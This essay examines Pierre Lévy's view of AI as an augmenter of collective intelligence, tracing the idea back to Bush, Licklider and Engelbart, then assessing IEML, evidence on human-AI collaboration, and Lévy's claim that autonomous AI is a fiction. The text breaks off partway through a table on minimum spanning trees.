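# Pierre Lévy and the tradition of intelligence augmentation, from Engelbart to generative AI

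## What did Licklider and Engelbart mean by augmenting human thought?

Pierre Lévy (born 1956) is a French-language philosopher whose best-known book, from 1994, is about collective intelligence, the ability of a group or society to remember, learn and solve problems together. He thinks computers, including generative AI, should extend human thinking, and he regards autonomous AI as a fiction. In *Vers un changement de paradigme en intelligence artificielle* ("Towards a paradigm change in artificial intelligence"), Lévy (2021) names as forerunners of this position Vannevar Bush, J.C.R. Licklider, Douglas Engelbart and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, who he says mainly wanted to augment human cognition rather than imitate it.

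That list appears in a single footnote, where Lévy does not explain what he owes to each name on it. The older texts are more informative. Their common aim is usually called intelligence augmentation, which means using tools, methods and training to make people better at handling complex problems, instead of building machines to replace them.

The earliest of these texts is "As We May Think", a 1945 magazine article in which Bush, an American engineer and science administrator, described an imaginary desk called the memex. Its owner would keep all his books, records and letters in it on microfilm, and could permanently join any two items by tapping a key, linking a series of them into a trail. Bush imagined a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades, builds a trail through histories and textbooks on elasticity, and years later copies the whole trail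 for a friend's memex. The memex was chiefly for finding and connecting what people had already written down, whereas Licklider and Engelbart wanted the machine to do work while a person was still thinking through a problem.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, used the title phrase to mean a close partnership in which people and computers each do the part of thinking they do best. He took the term from biology, using the fig tree as his example. The tree depends on a single kind of insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. He excluded machines that merely lengthen the operator's arm or sharpen his eye, because only the operator does any thinking. He also excluded the large control systems of his day, in which operators did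 whatever jobs the engineers had failed to automate and helped the machine more than it helped them.

Licklider's evidence that people needed a computer as a partner came from watching himself. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he considered work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experimental results on how the intelligibility of speech depends on the ratio of speech to noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the data comparable, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he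 chose which problems to attempt largely by whether he could manage the clerical work.

One man's incomplete diary cannot support a general figure for technical work. Licklider admitted that the sample was inadequate, and he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. His argument depends only on the claim that much of the time people set aside for thinking goes to operations that machines do better, whatever the exact percentage. The story of the six experiments makes that claim easy to believe.

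In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, supply the motives, formulate hypotheses, ask the questions, define the criteria and judge the results. They also handle improbable situations for which the computer has no routine. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, transforms figures, draws graphs, and generally does the routine work between decisions. Licklider kept this division flexible. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he let the computer suggest courses of action, diagnose and match patterns in a secondary role. He thought that in many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them.

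Most of the paper is about the obstacles. A computer user in 1960 had to think a problem through beforehand and then wait for the result. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. He formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets 47 seconds of calculation and a 20-foot sheet of numbers that gives him only a tactic to test by simulation, by which time the battle is over. Licklider wanted the computer to help a person work out what the question was, and to respond fast enough to affect the person's next thought. He therefore called for time-sharing, which divides one expensive computer among many users, for larger and better organised memories, and for a display surface on which person and computer could both draw. Language seemed to him perhaps the most serious obstacle, because programmers had to specify every step for a computer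 instead of giving it a goal, as they would a person.

Licklider wrote mostly about one person working with one computer. He did foresee a network of "thinking centers", part library and part computer, within 10 or 15 years, and he briefly discussed teams in connection with wall displays. He reported that laboratory experiments had repeatedly shown that operators who coordinated informally around a large shared display had advantages over operators at separate consoles whose actions a computer tried to coordinate.

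### Engelbart's system

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, saw the computer as one part of everything a person uses to think. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. This includes understanding a problem faster, or gaining a useful understanding of one that was previously too complex. Engelbart had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers, whether they last twenty minutes or twenty years, and he explicitly excluded isolated clever tricks.

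Engelbart thought that nobody handles complex problems with native ability alone. People already work with language, artifacts and methods in which they have training, and he called the combination the H-LAM/T system (Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained). He doubted that intelligence limited most people's effectiveness, and thought it more promising to look for improvements in the parts of the system that people can redesign.

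Engelbart illustrates the system with an imagined architect, who is designing a building for a steep hillside at a screen about three feet on a side. The architect points at two places on the site, and the computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", displays the distance and elevation between them. He enters a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls, inspects the structure that appears, and adjusts it. He wonders whether sun glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above. The clerk calculates that a single window will throw a strong glare across the road from 6 to 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Later he has the clerk combine the daily movements of the future occupants to show where congestion might arise. Engelbart does not label the system's components in this scene, but all of them appear in it.

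| Part of the system | What Engelbart means by it | In the architect's case |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The person whose understanding and goals the system serves | The architect, who thinks up the layouts and must decide what to do about the glare |
| Language | The concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them | Symbols for trees and utility connections; linked lists of specifications that grow with the design |
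| Artifacts | Physical objects for comfort and for handling things, materials and symbols | Screen, keyboard, pointer and computer |
| Methodology | The procedures and strategies by which a person organises work towards a goal | Moving from site to outer form to interior to the occupants' routines, with lists of points to study later |
| Training | The practice that makes a person's skill in the other means effective | The practice that lets him point and key in commands rapidly |

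The architect saves the finished design and the reasoning behind it on a tape. A builder, a client or another architect can load the tape, explore the design and attach notes for later users, much as the friend in Bush's story receives a trail.

Engelbart insisted on treating all this as one system because changing one part alters what the other parts can do. He gave the example of a typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage the writer sweeps it across. Redrafting becomes easy, so the writer can put down a first draft in any order. He can also manage more elaborate files and procedures, which make further ways of working possible. By this reasoning, an architect who received the screen but kept the methods of the drawing board would miss much of the benefit.

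The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits the world view of its speakers. Engelbart added the hypothesis that the physical means by which people handle symbols affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He tried to support this with an experiment. He could not yet test a much better tool, so he made an existing one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. The sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds to type and 20 seconds to write in ordinary handwriting. With the brick attached, it took 65 seconds, or 42 if the writer made the letters large.

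Engelbart went on to ask how commerce, government and mathematics would have developed if every pencil had been so clumsy. The timings show only that a bad tool makes writing about three times slower, which few people would dispute. The idea that slower writing would have led to different concepts and a different society remains conjecture. Engelbart said only that the exercise gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support.

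In the report's research plan, Engelbart applied the same thinking to the researchers. He proposed starting with four to six people who would work on improving their own computer programming, specifically the kind their research required. They would immediately use whatever they built to build the next thing. He chose programming partly because it is easy to test whether a program runs, and partly because designing aids for solving complex problems is itself a complex problem, so the researchers would be among the people they were trying to help. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group should introduce more formal measurement. Once the approach had proved successful, one activity, which he described as lifting itself by its bootstraps, would continue improving the researchers' own tools while another developed systems for people outside the laboratory.

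Engelbart expected augmentation to help groups more than individuals. In a long fictional demonstration, a character called Joe describes colleagues at linked stations who work on one shared body of notes and arguments, where anyone can attach an objection to the exact point it concerns. Joe reports that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the computers. These figures are part of the fiction, and nobody had measured them. The passage is the closest the two founding texts come to Lévy's collective intelligence, though it describes only a laboratory team.

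In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a working system with text and graphics on a screen, interactive editing and a mouse. In the undated essay *IA or AI?*, van Emden, a computer scientist who had himself promoted intelligence augmentation, recalls that the great gains expected in intelligence did not follow. He blames a faulty analogy with writing and print. Those technologies became powerful aids to thought, he argues, mostly because of the culture that grew up around them over centuries: mathematical notation, publishers and editors, libraries, learned societies, and journals with reviewers. He thinks Engelbart had no appreciation of this.

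This objection is too harsh as a criticism of the theory, since language, methodology and training make up most of the H-LAM/T system, and Engelbart warned that new equipment would need a good deal of research into how to use it. The objection is stronger against his timetable. He hoped for clear gains among his programmers within about a year, and Joe's pupils acquire striking abilities after fifteen hours of training. A small group can invent methods for itself that quickly, but it is much less clear that it can provide what editors, librarians and reviewers provide to readers they never meet.

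### Augmentation and artificial intelligence

The rival programme to augmentation was artificial intelligence, an expression Lévy traces to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, whose participants included the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He describes the field as the branch of computer science that tries to model and simulate human intelligence as a whole, not just to solve particular problems. A program that proves theorems unaided succeeds by the Dartmouth standard even if no mathematician learns anything from it. Engelbart's test would be whether the program helps mathematicians understand or solve things they couldn't before. In a 1992 conference paper, van Emden urged the AI community to work on augmentation instead, a message he later condensed into "IA rather than AI".

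In the 1960s the sides were less distinct. In 1962 Licklider became the first director of the computing office at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to Stockman's *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis* (2024), ARPA paid for Engelbart's work, and Licklider's former office also funded Minsky's AI laboratory. Minsky named Licklider as one of his mentors, but Stockman considers Minsky's philosophy, which centred on giving human thought to a machine, entirely different from Licklider's and Engelbart's.

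Engelbart listed artificial intelligence among the disciplines that augmentation researchers should borrow from. He admired the programming techniques that Allen Newell, J.C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had devised to simulate human thought, and pointed out that their lists link one item to the next as Bush's trails do. He at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, but came to accept it. He explained that the person's native intelligence stays the same, and that the greater intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, language, tools and methods. He wrote that, in this sense, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

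Licklider conceded much more. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively its own. He cited as a sign of progress a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. Symbiosis would fill the "fairly long interim" before machines took over. He based the length of this interim on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Counting from 1960, that left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 years "may be 10 or 500".

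The range is so wide that Licklider hardly commits to a date, but he does predict that augmentation will come before machines that think alone. This may be partly tactical, since he said he was conceding the distant future to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". But the word "other" puts him among the enthusiasts, and he gives no sign of thinking the concession false. In the blog post *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also reads the paper as a case for a period of augmentation that may prove transient on the path to full automation but lasts long enough to deserve thought. Lévy can fairly cite Licklider for the aim of augmentation, but not for the view that autonomous AI is a fiction, because Licklider expected it to arrive.

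## How does Lévy carry augmentation from individuals to societies, and do groups gain from AI?

Lévy seldom discusses his forerunners at length. Besides the 2021 footnote, his clearest acknowledgement of them is in *La pyramide algorithmique* ("The algorithmic pyramid"), a short history of computing (Lévy, 2017). He credits Engelbart with imagining the mouse, icons, multiple windows and hypertext in the 1960s, long before ordinary computers had them. He names Licklider, Engelbart and the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson as visionaries who saw the computer as a medium of communication when almost nobody else did. His bibliography lists Engelbart's 1962 report, Licklider's 1960 paper and a book by Whorf, whose hypothesis about language Engelbart had extended to tools. Lévy had worked on neighbouring subjects since at least 1990, when he published the book that became *As Tecnologias da Inteligência*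 in Portuguese, with chapters on hypertext, the personal computer, the politics of interfaces and groupware (software for teams).

In the 2017 history, Lévy praises Engelbart's interfaces but does not discuss the theory behind them. He takes more from Berners-Lee. As Lévy tells it, the Internet gave every computer an address, and the Web then gave every piece of data an address, which turned many separate databases into a single virtual one. Lévy wants to add a layer that gives every concept an address. He told Art Farley and Massimo Lollini, in the interview *Collective Intelligence, the Future of Internet and the IEML* (2019), that Berners-Lee had meant the Web as a tool for collective intelligence from the beginning, even if Berners-Lee did not use the phrase.

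### From expert systems to a shared memory

Lévy extends augmentation from individuals to societies starting with the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. To build one, engineers read a field's documentation and question its specialists at length, because specialists mostly express what they know as stories, examples and typical cases. The engineers then rewrite this knowledge as rules that a computer can execute. Lévy already called such systems media for transmitting expertise in the title of a 1991 article. In 2021 he explained that an expert system packages a particular skill and makes it available wherever people need it, even when the specialist is absent. On this view, a mechanic who diagnoses a fault with a program is drawing on other mechanics he may never meet, much as a reader draws on an author. Licklider, by contrast, treated the machine itself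 as the analyst's partner.

Lévy's 1994 book extended this from one specialist and one user to everybody. It defines collective intelligence as intelligence that is distributed everywhere, constantly enhanced, coordinated in real time, and able to put people's skills to effective use. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*, quotes the premise from the English translation: "No one knows everything, everyone knows something, all knowledge resides in humanity." A community therefore has to find out its members' diverse skills before it can use them. New communication systems should then give members a common "virtual universe of knowledge" in which to coordinate. Nielsen notes that others had used the term "collective intelligence" before, but as far as he knows Lévy was the first to develop it.

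Lévy's definition describes an ideal as much as a fact. Knowledge may well be spread across a whole population, but a society that cannot find or combine it falls short of that ideal. Lévy said in the 2019 interview that he had wanted to indicate a direction for the Internet and had not predicted that it would go that way.

Lévy also said there that collective intelligence is scalable, so a principle that works in a small group can be applied in a larger one. He gave his own teaching as an example. His students took notes on Twitter under a class hashtag, compared their summaries and answered one another's questions. With 200 people in the room, he could see at once what they had misunderstood. Farley objected that a class has a professor to say which interpretation is right, while people on the Internet settle into groups that confirm what they already think. Lévy replied that every student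 could read and answer all the others, and that truth emerges from conversation among people who practise critical thinking. This does not fully answer Farley, because a class has someone whose job is to teach critical thinking and correct mistakes. Van Emden's complaint that Engelbart overlooked editors and reviewers applies here too.

Lévy uses stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment, to explain how millions of people can coordinate without a professor or a plan. An ant leaves a scent trail and other ants follow it. People online leave links, tags, comments, purchases and "likes", and each slightly changes what other people find. Google's original search algorithm, which Lévy cites, works this way. It ranks a page highly if it receives many links from pages that themselves receive many links, so a person who adds a link for private reasons also helps strangers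 find the page. In *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Lévy (2025) calls such traces "electronic pheromones" and adds that they also train AI systems.

A trace shows that somebody paid attention to something, but it is a poor guide to whether that thing was true or useful. Lévy accepts that the process is opaque and gives too little room to deliberation. In an essay that his company, INTLEKT (2023), put online, he describes a better process as a cycle of deliberation, decision, action and observation, with a central shared memory that supports every phase. A town that floods, for example, would first discuss whether its main problem is the drains, the houses on low ground or the late warnings. It would then choose a measure, carry it out, observe what happens in the next storm and record the result so that a later council need not start again. Lévy emphasises the first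 phase most, because how a group defines its problem influences everything it does afterwards, including how it organises its records. He calls collective intelligence "reflexive" when people can see what they are thinking and doing together.

Lévy does not compare this cycle with Engelbart's work, but the comparison clarifies what he adds. Engelbart's fictional researchers know one another, share a task and deliberately attach their objections to a common set of notes. Lévy includes people who have no common task and may not realise that they are coordinating. He also concentrates on language, which is one part of Engelbart's H-LAM/T system. A society's museums, hospitals and laboratories each classify the world differently and cannot settle their terms in a meeting, as a team can, so Lévy proposes a new language for them.

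### A language for the shared memory

Lévy designed the language, IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage), to repair a weakness of symbolic AI, which reasons over explicitly written concepts and rules. Wikidata, schema.org and the CIDOC-CRM model organise concepts for encyclopaedias, websites and cultural institutions, but each has its own definitions, which makes it hard to combine their knowledge. Lévy argues that people from different trades have less trouble because they share a natural language that already connects their concepts. He illustrates these connections with the sentence "I am painting the small room in blue".

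| Relation | In the sentence | In IEML |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-definition | The reader knows what "room" means through other words, which have definitions of their own | The dictionary explains its words by means of one another |
| Composition | Grammar makes "I" the person acting and "the small room" the thing acted on | A regular grammar assigns roles such as process, initiator, time, place and manner |
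| Substitution | "Red" or "yellow" could take the place of "blue", but "grandfather" could not | About 3,000 words stand in tables of possible alternatives |

In IEML, relations of meaning follow from grammar, so a program can calculate them. If two expressions describing an action differ only in that one has "red" where the other has "blue", a program can use the table of colours to identify them as variants of the same action, even if nobody has recorded that fact. Lévy expects programs to handle analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" in the same way. A museum and a hospital could keep their own classifications and still exchange parts of them, because both classifications would consist of the same words combined by the same rules. These calculations don't establish whether a statement is true, and Lévy pointed out in 2017 that people can lie in IEML as they can in any other language.

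Hardly anyone would learn such a language for everyday use, so Lévy assigns the translation to neural AI, which learns statistical patterns from data. In INTLEKT's published design, one neural model translates between the user's ordinary language and IEML. Another sorts stored data into a community's categories and generates new text or images from instructions in IEML. In the 2025 version, the user writes ordinary prose and the IEML stays hidden.

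This design conflicts with the argument for having IEML. In 2021 Lévy wrote that AI cannot use natural language as its common code because computers, lacking bodies and common sense, cannot resolve its ambiguities correctly. But a neural model has to resolve them in order to translate into IEML. His sentence about the small room has two readings: a decorator may be covering the walls with blue paint, or an artist may be making a picture of the room in shades of blue. IEML allows each expression only one meaning, so the neural model must choose a reading before IEML can help. The conflict was already present in the 2021 article, which has neural networks sort text into IEML categories, so a change of mind between 2021 and 2023 does not explain it. The 2025 article asserts within a few pages both that machines cannot disambiguate and that neural models will translate natural language automatically.

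Current language models translate and summarise ordinary prose well, which they could hardly do without finding the right sense of most words. Machines can therefore usually disambiguate language, which undercuts Lévy's main reason for saying that AI needs an artificial language. When the neural model does choose the wrong sense, IEML preserves the mistake in a form that looks exact.

A more modest argument for IEML still holds. People can inspect, correct and reuse an explicit record more easily than the internal numbers of a neural network. Libraries use classification codes for similar reasons, even though librarians can read the books, and Lévy suggested comparing IEML with the Dewey system. But IEML would then have to work better than a simpler arrangement, in which a language model matches the categories of one database directly to those of another and people check the result. Deciding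 between them would take trials that measure cost and error, because the principle that machines cannot understand ambiguous language is no longer enough to decide the question.

IEML has found little use so far. In 2017 Lévy described it as a prototype. In 2019 he said in an interview that translating natural language into IEML was difficult ("I know because we tried"), that three or four people were well versed in it, and that he expected concrete applications in one to three years. In January 2025 he was still writing about what would happen if IEML became a standard, and its dictionary had translations in two languages, French and English, as in 2017. This slow progress matters more for IEML than for a tool that serves one person, because a common code becomes valuable only when many communities share it.

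### What happens when people work with AI

Lévy's wider claim, which does not depend on IEML, is that neural AI already extends and amplifies the collective intelligence that produced its training data. He gives the example of people who use the image generator Midjourney, who exchange prompts and improve one another's skills. By 2023, more than a million of them were on its chat servers. The example shows that an AI product can bring people together to learn. Showing that AI makes a group more capable would also require comparing what the group can do with and without it.

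Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered over 100 experimental studies that reported more than 300 effects, and registered their method before they began. They compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did significantly worse on average, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so the combinations scored, on average, almost a quarter of a standard deviation below the better partner. However, combining the two brought gains where humans alone outperformed the AI, and losses where the AI alone outperformed the humans.

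This is a demanding standard for augmentation. A doctor might diagnose 70 per cent of cases correctly alone and 80 per cent with an AI system that reaches 90 per cent by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues would record a loss, but by Engelbart's definition the doctor has been augmented, because she handles complex problems better than before. Their result instead counts against the belief, which Licklider encouraged, that a person and a computer together will do better than either could separately. If the pattern holds, once AI overtakes people at a task, human involvement will tend to worsen the results unless people learn when to defer. The experiments are older than the models of 2025 and 2026, however, and people may have become better or worse at working with AI since then.

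The meta-analysis concerns people and AI performing particular tasks, whereas Lévy is interested in communities that accumulate knowledge over years. Science is a good place to look for AI's effects on such communities, partly because Lévy told Farley and Lollini that most of humanity might one day work as the scientific community does now. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI in their work, up from 37 per cent in 2024. Only 27 per cent thought they had adequate training, and only 22 per cent of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

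A tool that saves each scientist time may do less for science as a whole. If AI let everyone in a laboratory produce hypotheses twice as fast, but each experiment took as long as before, every member would save hours of work. The laboratory would test no more ideas than it used to, though, and its backlog of untested ones would grow. In Lévy's cycle, AI would have sped up deliberation without speeding up the action and observation that show which ideas are right. The laboratory would still gain if the longer list contained better ideas and its members could pick them out.

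Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI tools raise the impact of the individual scientists who use them, while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of subjects. This narrowing is a more serious problem for Lévy than a disappointing average score, because his idea of collective intelligence relies on people knowing different things. His 2023 essay describes one way AI could reduce that variety. He warns that neural models reflect common opinion, and that a "dangerous epistemological vicious circle" may follow as AI produces more of the data on which later models train.

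### A design for groups

If groups do not benefit automatically when their members use AI, one option is to design AI for the group itself. In *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence*, Kehler, Page and colleagues (2025) propose AI that contributes ideas to the discussion as an agent and also organises and stores the knowledge the group produces. They agree with Lévy that AI is a product of human cognition and that people must decide what it is for. However, they don't cite Lévy, Engelbart or Licklider, and they take their view of AI as a "cultural and social technology" from a 2025 article by Henry Farrell and others. Their proposal therefore resembles Lévy's but shows no sign of deriving from it.

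Kehler and colleagues need no artificial language, because they build the group's memory from its members' judgements. The system asks people to compare two options at a time and converts their choices into scores. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores:

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

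In their example, ten people compare three shapes for the handle of a spatula. Seven prefer A to B, eight prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C. These answers are hard to reconcile, because A beats B and B beats C by wide margins but A only narrowly beats C. The method gives each shape a score, choosing the scores that make the whole set of answers most likely. Kehler and colleagues report scores of approximately 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 for A, B and C, while solving the equations gives 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17. The scores rank the shapes and measure how strongly the group prefers each one, and the group can update them when new answers arrive.

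A second principle, minimum regret, helps the group decide when to try something unfamiliar. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one, and the group tries to keep the worst possible regret small. Kehler and colleagues compare this to bees. When one bee returns excited from a new flower bed, most of the hive stays put because great discoveries are rare. A few bees investigate, and if enough of them also return excited, the rest follow. Lévy would recognise this as collective intelligence, although the bees respond to one another directly as well as to a shared environment.

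The system would hide contributors' names during a discussion, so that people respond to an idea without knowing its author's rank. It would also bring together participants who disagree but have enough in common to understand each other. Twenty people can form 1,140 groups of three, far too many to try them all. The system would keep a record of who contributed what and let participants question a private language model built only from their deliberations. The record and model come close to the shared memory in Lévy's cycle, and they give deliberation the prominence he thinks it lacks online.

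The main example is a project on the future of biotechnology, which involves companies, investors, insurers, patient groups and public health bodies. The participants arrived at the idea of treating healthcare as an asset class instead of an expense. The language model's recommendations for doing this included a derivatives market in healthcare. Kehler and colleagues present the idea as a potential breakthrough, but for privacy reasons they cannot show details of the discussion. Pairwise comparison can show that the participants found an idea important, but not whether it would improve anyone's health. A group that shares a mistaken assumption can agree closely on a bad answer.

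Kehler and colleagues do not report a controlled test of the system. Their examples use technology from CrowdSmart, where Kehler is chief scientist, which is another reason to want one. In a fair test, similar groups would work on the same problem with the same AI model, but only some would use the comparisons and shared memory. Outside judges would then assess the solutions without knowing which groups produced them.

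## Why does Lévy call autonomous AI a fiction, and does his argument hold?

Lévy concludes that autonomous AI is a fiction because AI is a product of human cognition, a premise he shares with Kehler and colleagues. In this debate, "autonomous" can mean that a system does not derive from human work, that it operates without human steering, or that it pursues aims nobody gave it. Lévy seldom separates these meanings, and most of his evidence concerns where AI comes from.

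### His position from 2015 to 2026

In VICE's *How the Internet’s Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI*, a 2015 interview, Lévy called collective intelligence "the opposite of artificial intelligence", partly as a joking retort to a philosopher who had spoken of "collective stupidity". He complained that the people who wanted to make computers smart got all the funding, whereas he wanted to use computers to make people smarter. He was not rejecting the technology, having built expert systems himself, and he recalled that the specialists he interviewed for one of them went on to maintain it and became its masters. When the interviewer raised the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied that programs will never take power. He said they have no will or intention and would disintegrate if nobody maintained them.

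In 2021 Lévy distinguished AI research in the service of collective intelligence, which he supported, from the programme to build an autonomous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. By November 2025, in INTLEKT's *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence*, he was describing existing AI as a "mechanical interface" between the collective intelligence that produces the training data and the individuals who question the models. He thinks this interface amplifies both, and that the "fiction" of an autonomous AI surpassing human intelligence conceals this. In INTLEKT's *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence*, from January 2026, he adds that a model is a statistical compression of the digital memory on which it trained.

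Lévy is less certain in his later 2026 essays. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition* (INTLEKT, 2026), he calls a model that has adapted to one user through their conversations, documents and standing instructions an "artificial person". It uses the word "I" and remembers past exchanges, but he describes it as "singular without being autonomous". He very much doubts that it has an autonomous will, but suspends judgement because nobody can verify from outside whether it has an inner life.

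Three months later, in *Reading the Present*, Lévy (2026) lists "autonomous software agents" among the things that AI now makes available to everyone. He also expects robotic agents to control much of the world's connected machinery, but he does not withdraw his earlier claim. These statements are easiest to reconcile if he accepts that software can act without step-by-step direction but still denies that it has purposes of its own.

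### The case against autonomy

Lévy begins with the people on whom AI depends. Companies build the data centres, computer scientists write the software, employees sort the data, and testers correct the answers. Seven American firms spent more than 100 billion dollars on data centres between August and October 2025. Above all, people wrote the texts from which the models learn. In *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?*, an interview about young people and technology, Lévy (2025) compares this with the making of an expert system, in which an engineer turned a specialist's knowledge into rules. The crowd that produces the data now takes the specialist's place, and the neural network takes the engineer's.

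His next step depends on a theory of signs. Linguists distinguish a word's signifier, its material form as a sound or a string of characters, from its signified, the idea it brings to mind. Lévy holds that only the signifier exists for a machine. When a model produces the sentence about painting the small room blue, the reader supplies the colour, the room, and a speaker with some reason to paint it. The model can produce apt sentences because people arrange words according to their meaning, and an enormous body of text preserves those arrangements.

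Lévy uses the same theory to deny that machines are conscious. In his 2025 article on symbolism, he writes that felt experience belongs to an animal organism, and that meaning appears only to someone steeped in a culture. On this view, the user projects the person who seems to speak from the screen. He compares AI to a library, which doesn't remember anything, although people use it to remember.

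Lévy's last step is to tie intelligence to aims. In his 2023 essay for INTLEKT, he defines intelligence as the ability to formulate problems as well as solve them, and only a being that is trying to achieve something can have a problem. Such a being must be a "Self", with internal limits to maintain and goals of its own, such as feeding or reproducing. A bacterium running out of sugar therefore has a problem, but a calculator with a flat battery does not. Machines can look autonomous because they take over human abilities, but Lévy calls this "an optical illusion". Behind the machine he sees the collective intelligence and social relations that made it.

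Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make the best academic case for a similar view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which Kehler and colleagues draw on. They argue that large models are a new means of using information that other people have accumulated, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not primarily intelligent agents. Nobody thinks the price of wheat has intentions, for instance, yet it condenses what thousands of farmers and merchants know into one number that a baker can act on without knowing any of them.

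This version is easier to defend than Lévy's because it needs neither a theory of signs nor a view about consciousness. But the comparison with markets also works against him. A market can crash although no trader wanted it to, so a technology that consists entirely of human decisions can also behave in ways that nobody steers.

### What follows from human origins and missing minds

Lévy is right that AI derives from human work, but that doesn't mean it cannot work autonomously. In January 2026 he wrote that people, too, receive their languages, knowledge and skills from earlier generations. A mathematician learns nearly everything she knows from teachers and books, and can still prove a theorem without their help.

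His own definition of intelligence supports this objection. In 2023 he wrote that an intelligent being needs some autonomy but not self-sufficiency, since a self-sufficient being would have no problems to solve. This makes his 2015 remark about maintenance much weaker. Kings depended on farmers for food but still ruled them. A machine's dependence on people gives them control over it only while they are able and willing to stop maintaining it.

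The theory of signs is hard to reconcile with Lévy's account of calculation. In the 2025 article he explains that calculation is efficient because it ignores meaning. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper follows the same routine whether the numbers stand for sheep or euros, and an abacus gives the right answer without any concept of number. Lévy comes close to granting that machines can also get language right without understanding it when he writes that statistical models capture the relation between the form of a text and the meanings a reader finds in it. If they capture it well enough, their lack of consciousness need not make their work any worse.

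He has also been inconsistent about what machines lack. In 2023 he wrote that neural models correctly categorise forms they have never encountered. In the June 2025 interview he repeated the sentence but replaced "categorizing" with "conceptualizing". Five months later he listed the ability to conceptualise among the things AI lacks.

This could be loose wording, but INTLEKT's *Towards Reasonable Agents* (2023) contains a deeper conflict. There Lévy writes that AI will understand what people tell it when it can automatically turn a string of characters into a network of concepts. IEML, his artificial language, would supply the dictionary. This definition doesn't require a body, feelings or a culture. Either the right code is enough for understanding and machines can acquire it, or only living beings can understand and IEML cannot give machines that ability.

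### What AI can do without steering

In 2021 Lévy gave technical as well as philosophical reasons to doubt autonomous AI. He argued that neural networks needed carefully chosen data, could not tell causes from correlations, and gave results nobody could explain. They also failed to generalise beyond their training data, had no grasp of meaning, and could hardly accumulate knowledge from one project to the next. He thought progress had been slowing for some years, because slightly better performance now required several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He also said that most researchers, made cautious by earlier predictions, did not expect autonomous intelligent machines soon.

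Lévy's complaint about unexplained results has held up better than the rest of his argument. He was half right about diminishing returns, because progress by scale alone requires very large increases in computing. If each tenfold increase removed a tenth of a model's errors, a thousandfold increase would remove only about 27 per cent of them. But an improvement that looks small in tests of single steps can make a large difference in long tasks. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole proof correctly about 37 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent.

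Lévy seems to have noticed that his original claim would not hold up. INTLEKT's *IEML* (2022), an English version of the article that he updated after ChatGPT appeared, omits the passage on diminishing returns. In it, he calls the new systems remarkable advances but argues that more data and computing power seem unable to fix the root problem, a lack of real understanding. He still claims that machine learning fails to generalise. His remark about researchers' expectations may have been fair in 2021, but it is a poor guide to 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

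A result in theoretical computer science is a harder test of Lévy's views. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An engineer who knows the cost of each possible cable between four towns could use such an algorithm to find the cheapest way to connect them all.

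| Possible link | Cost | Decision, taking the cheapest links first |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | Accept |
| B–C | 2 | Accept |
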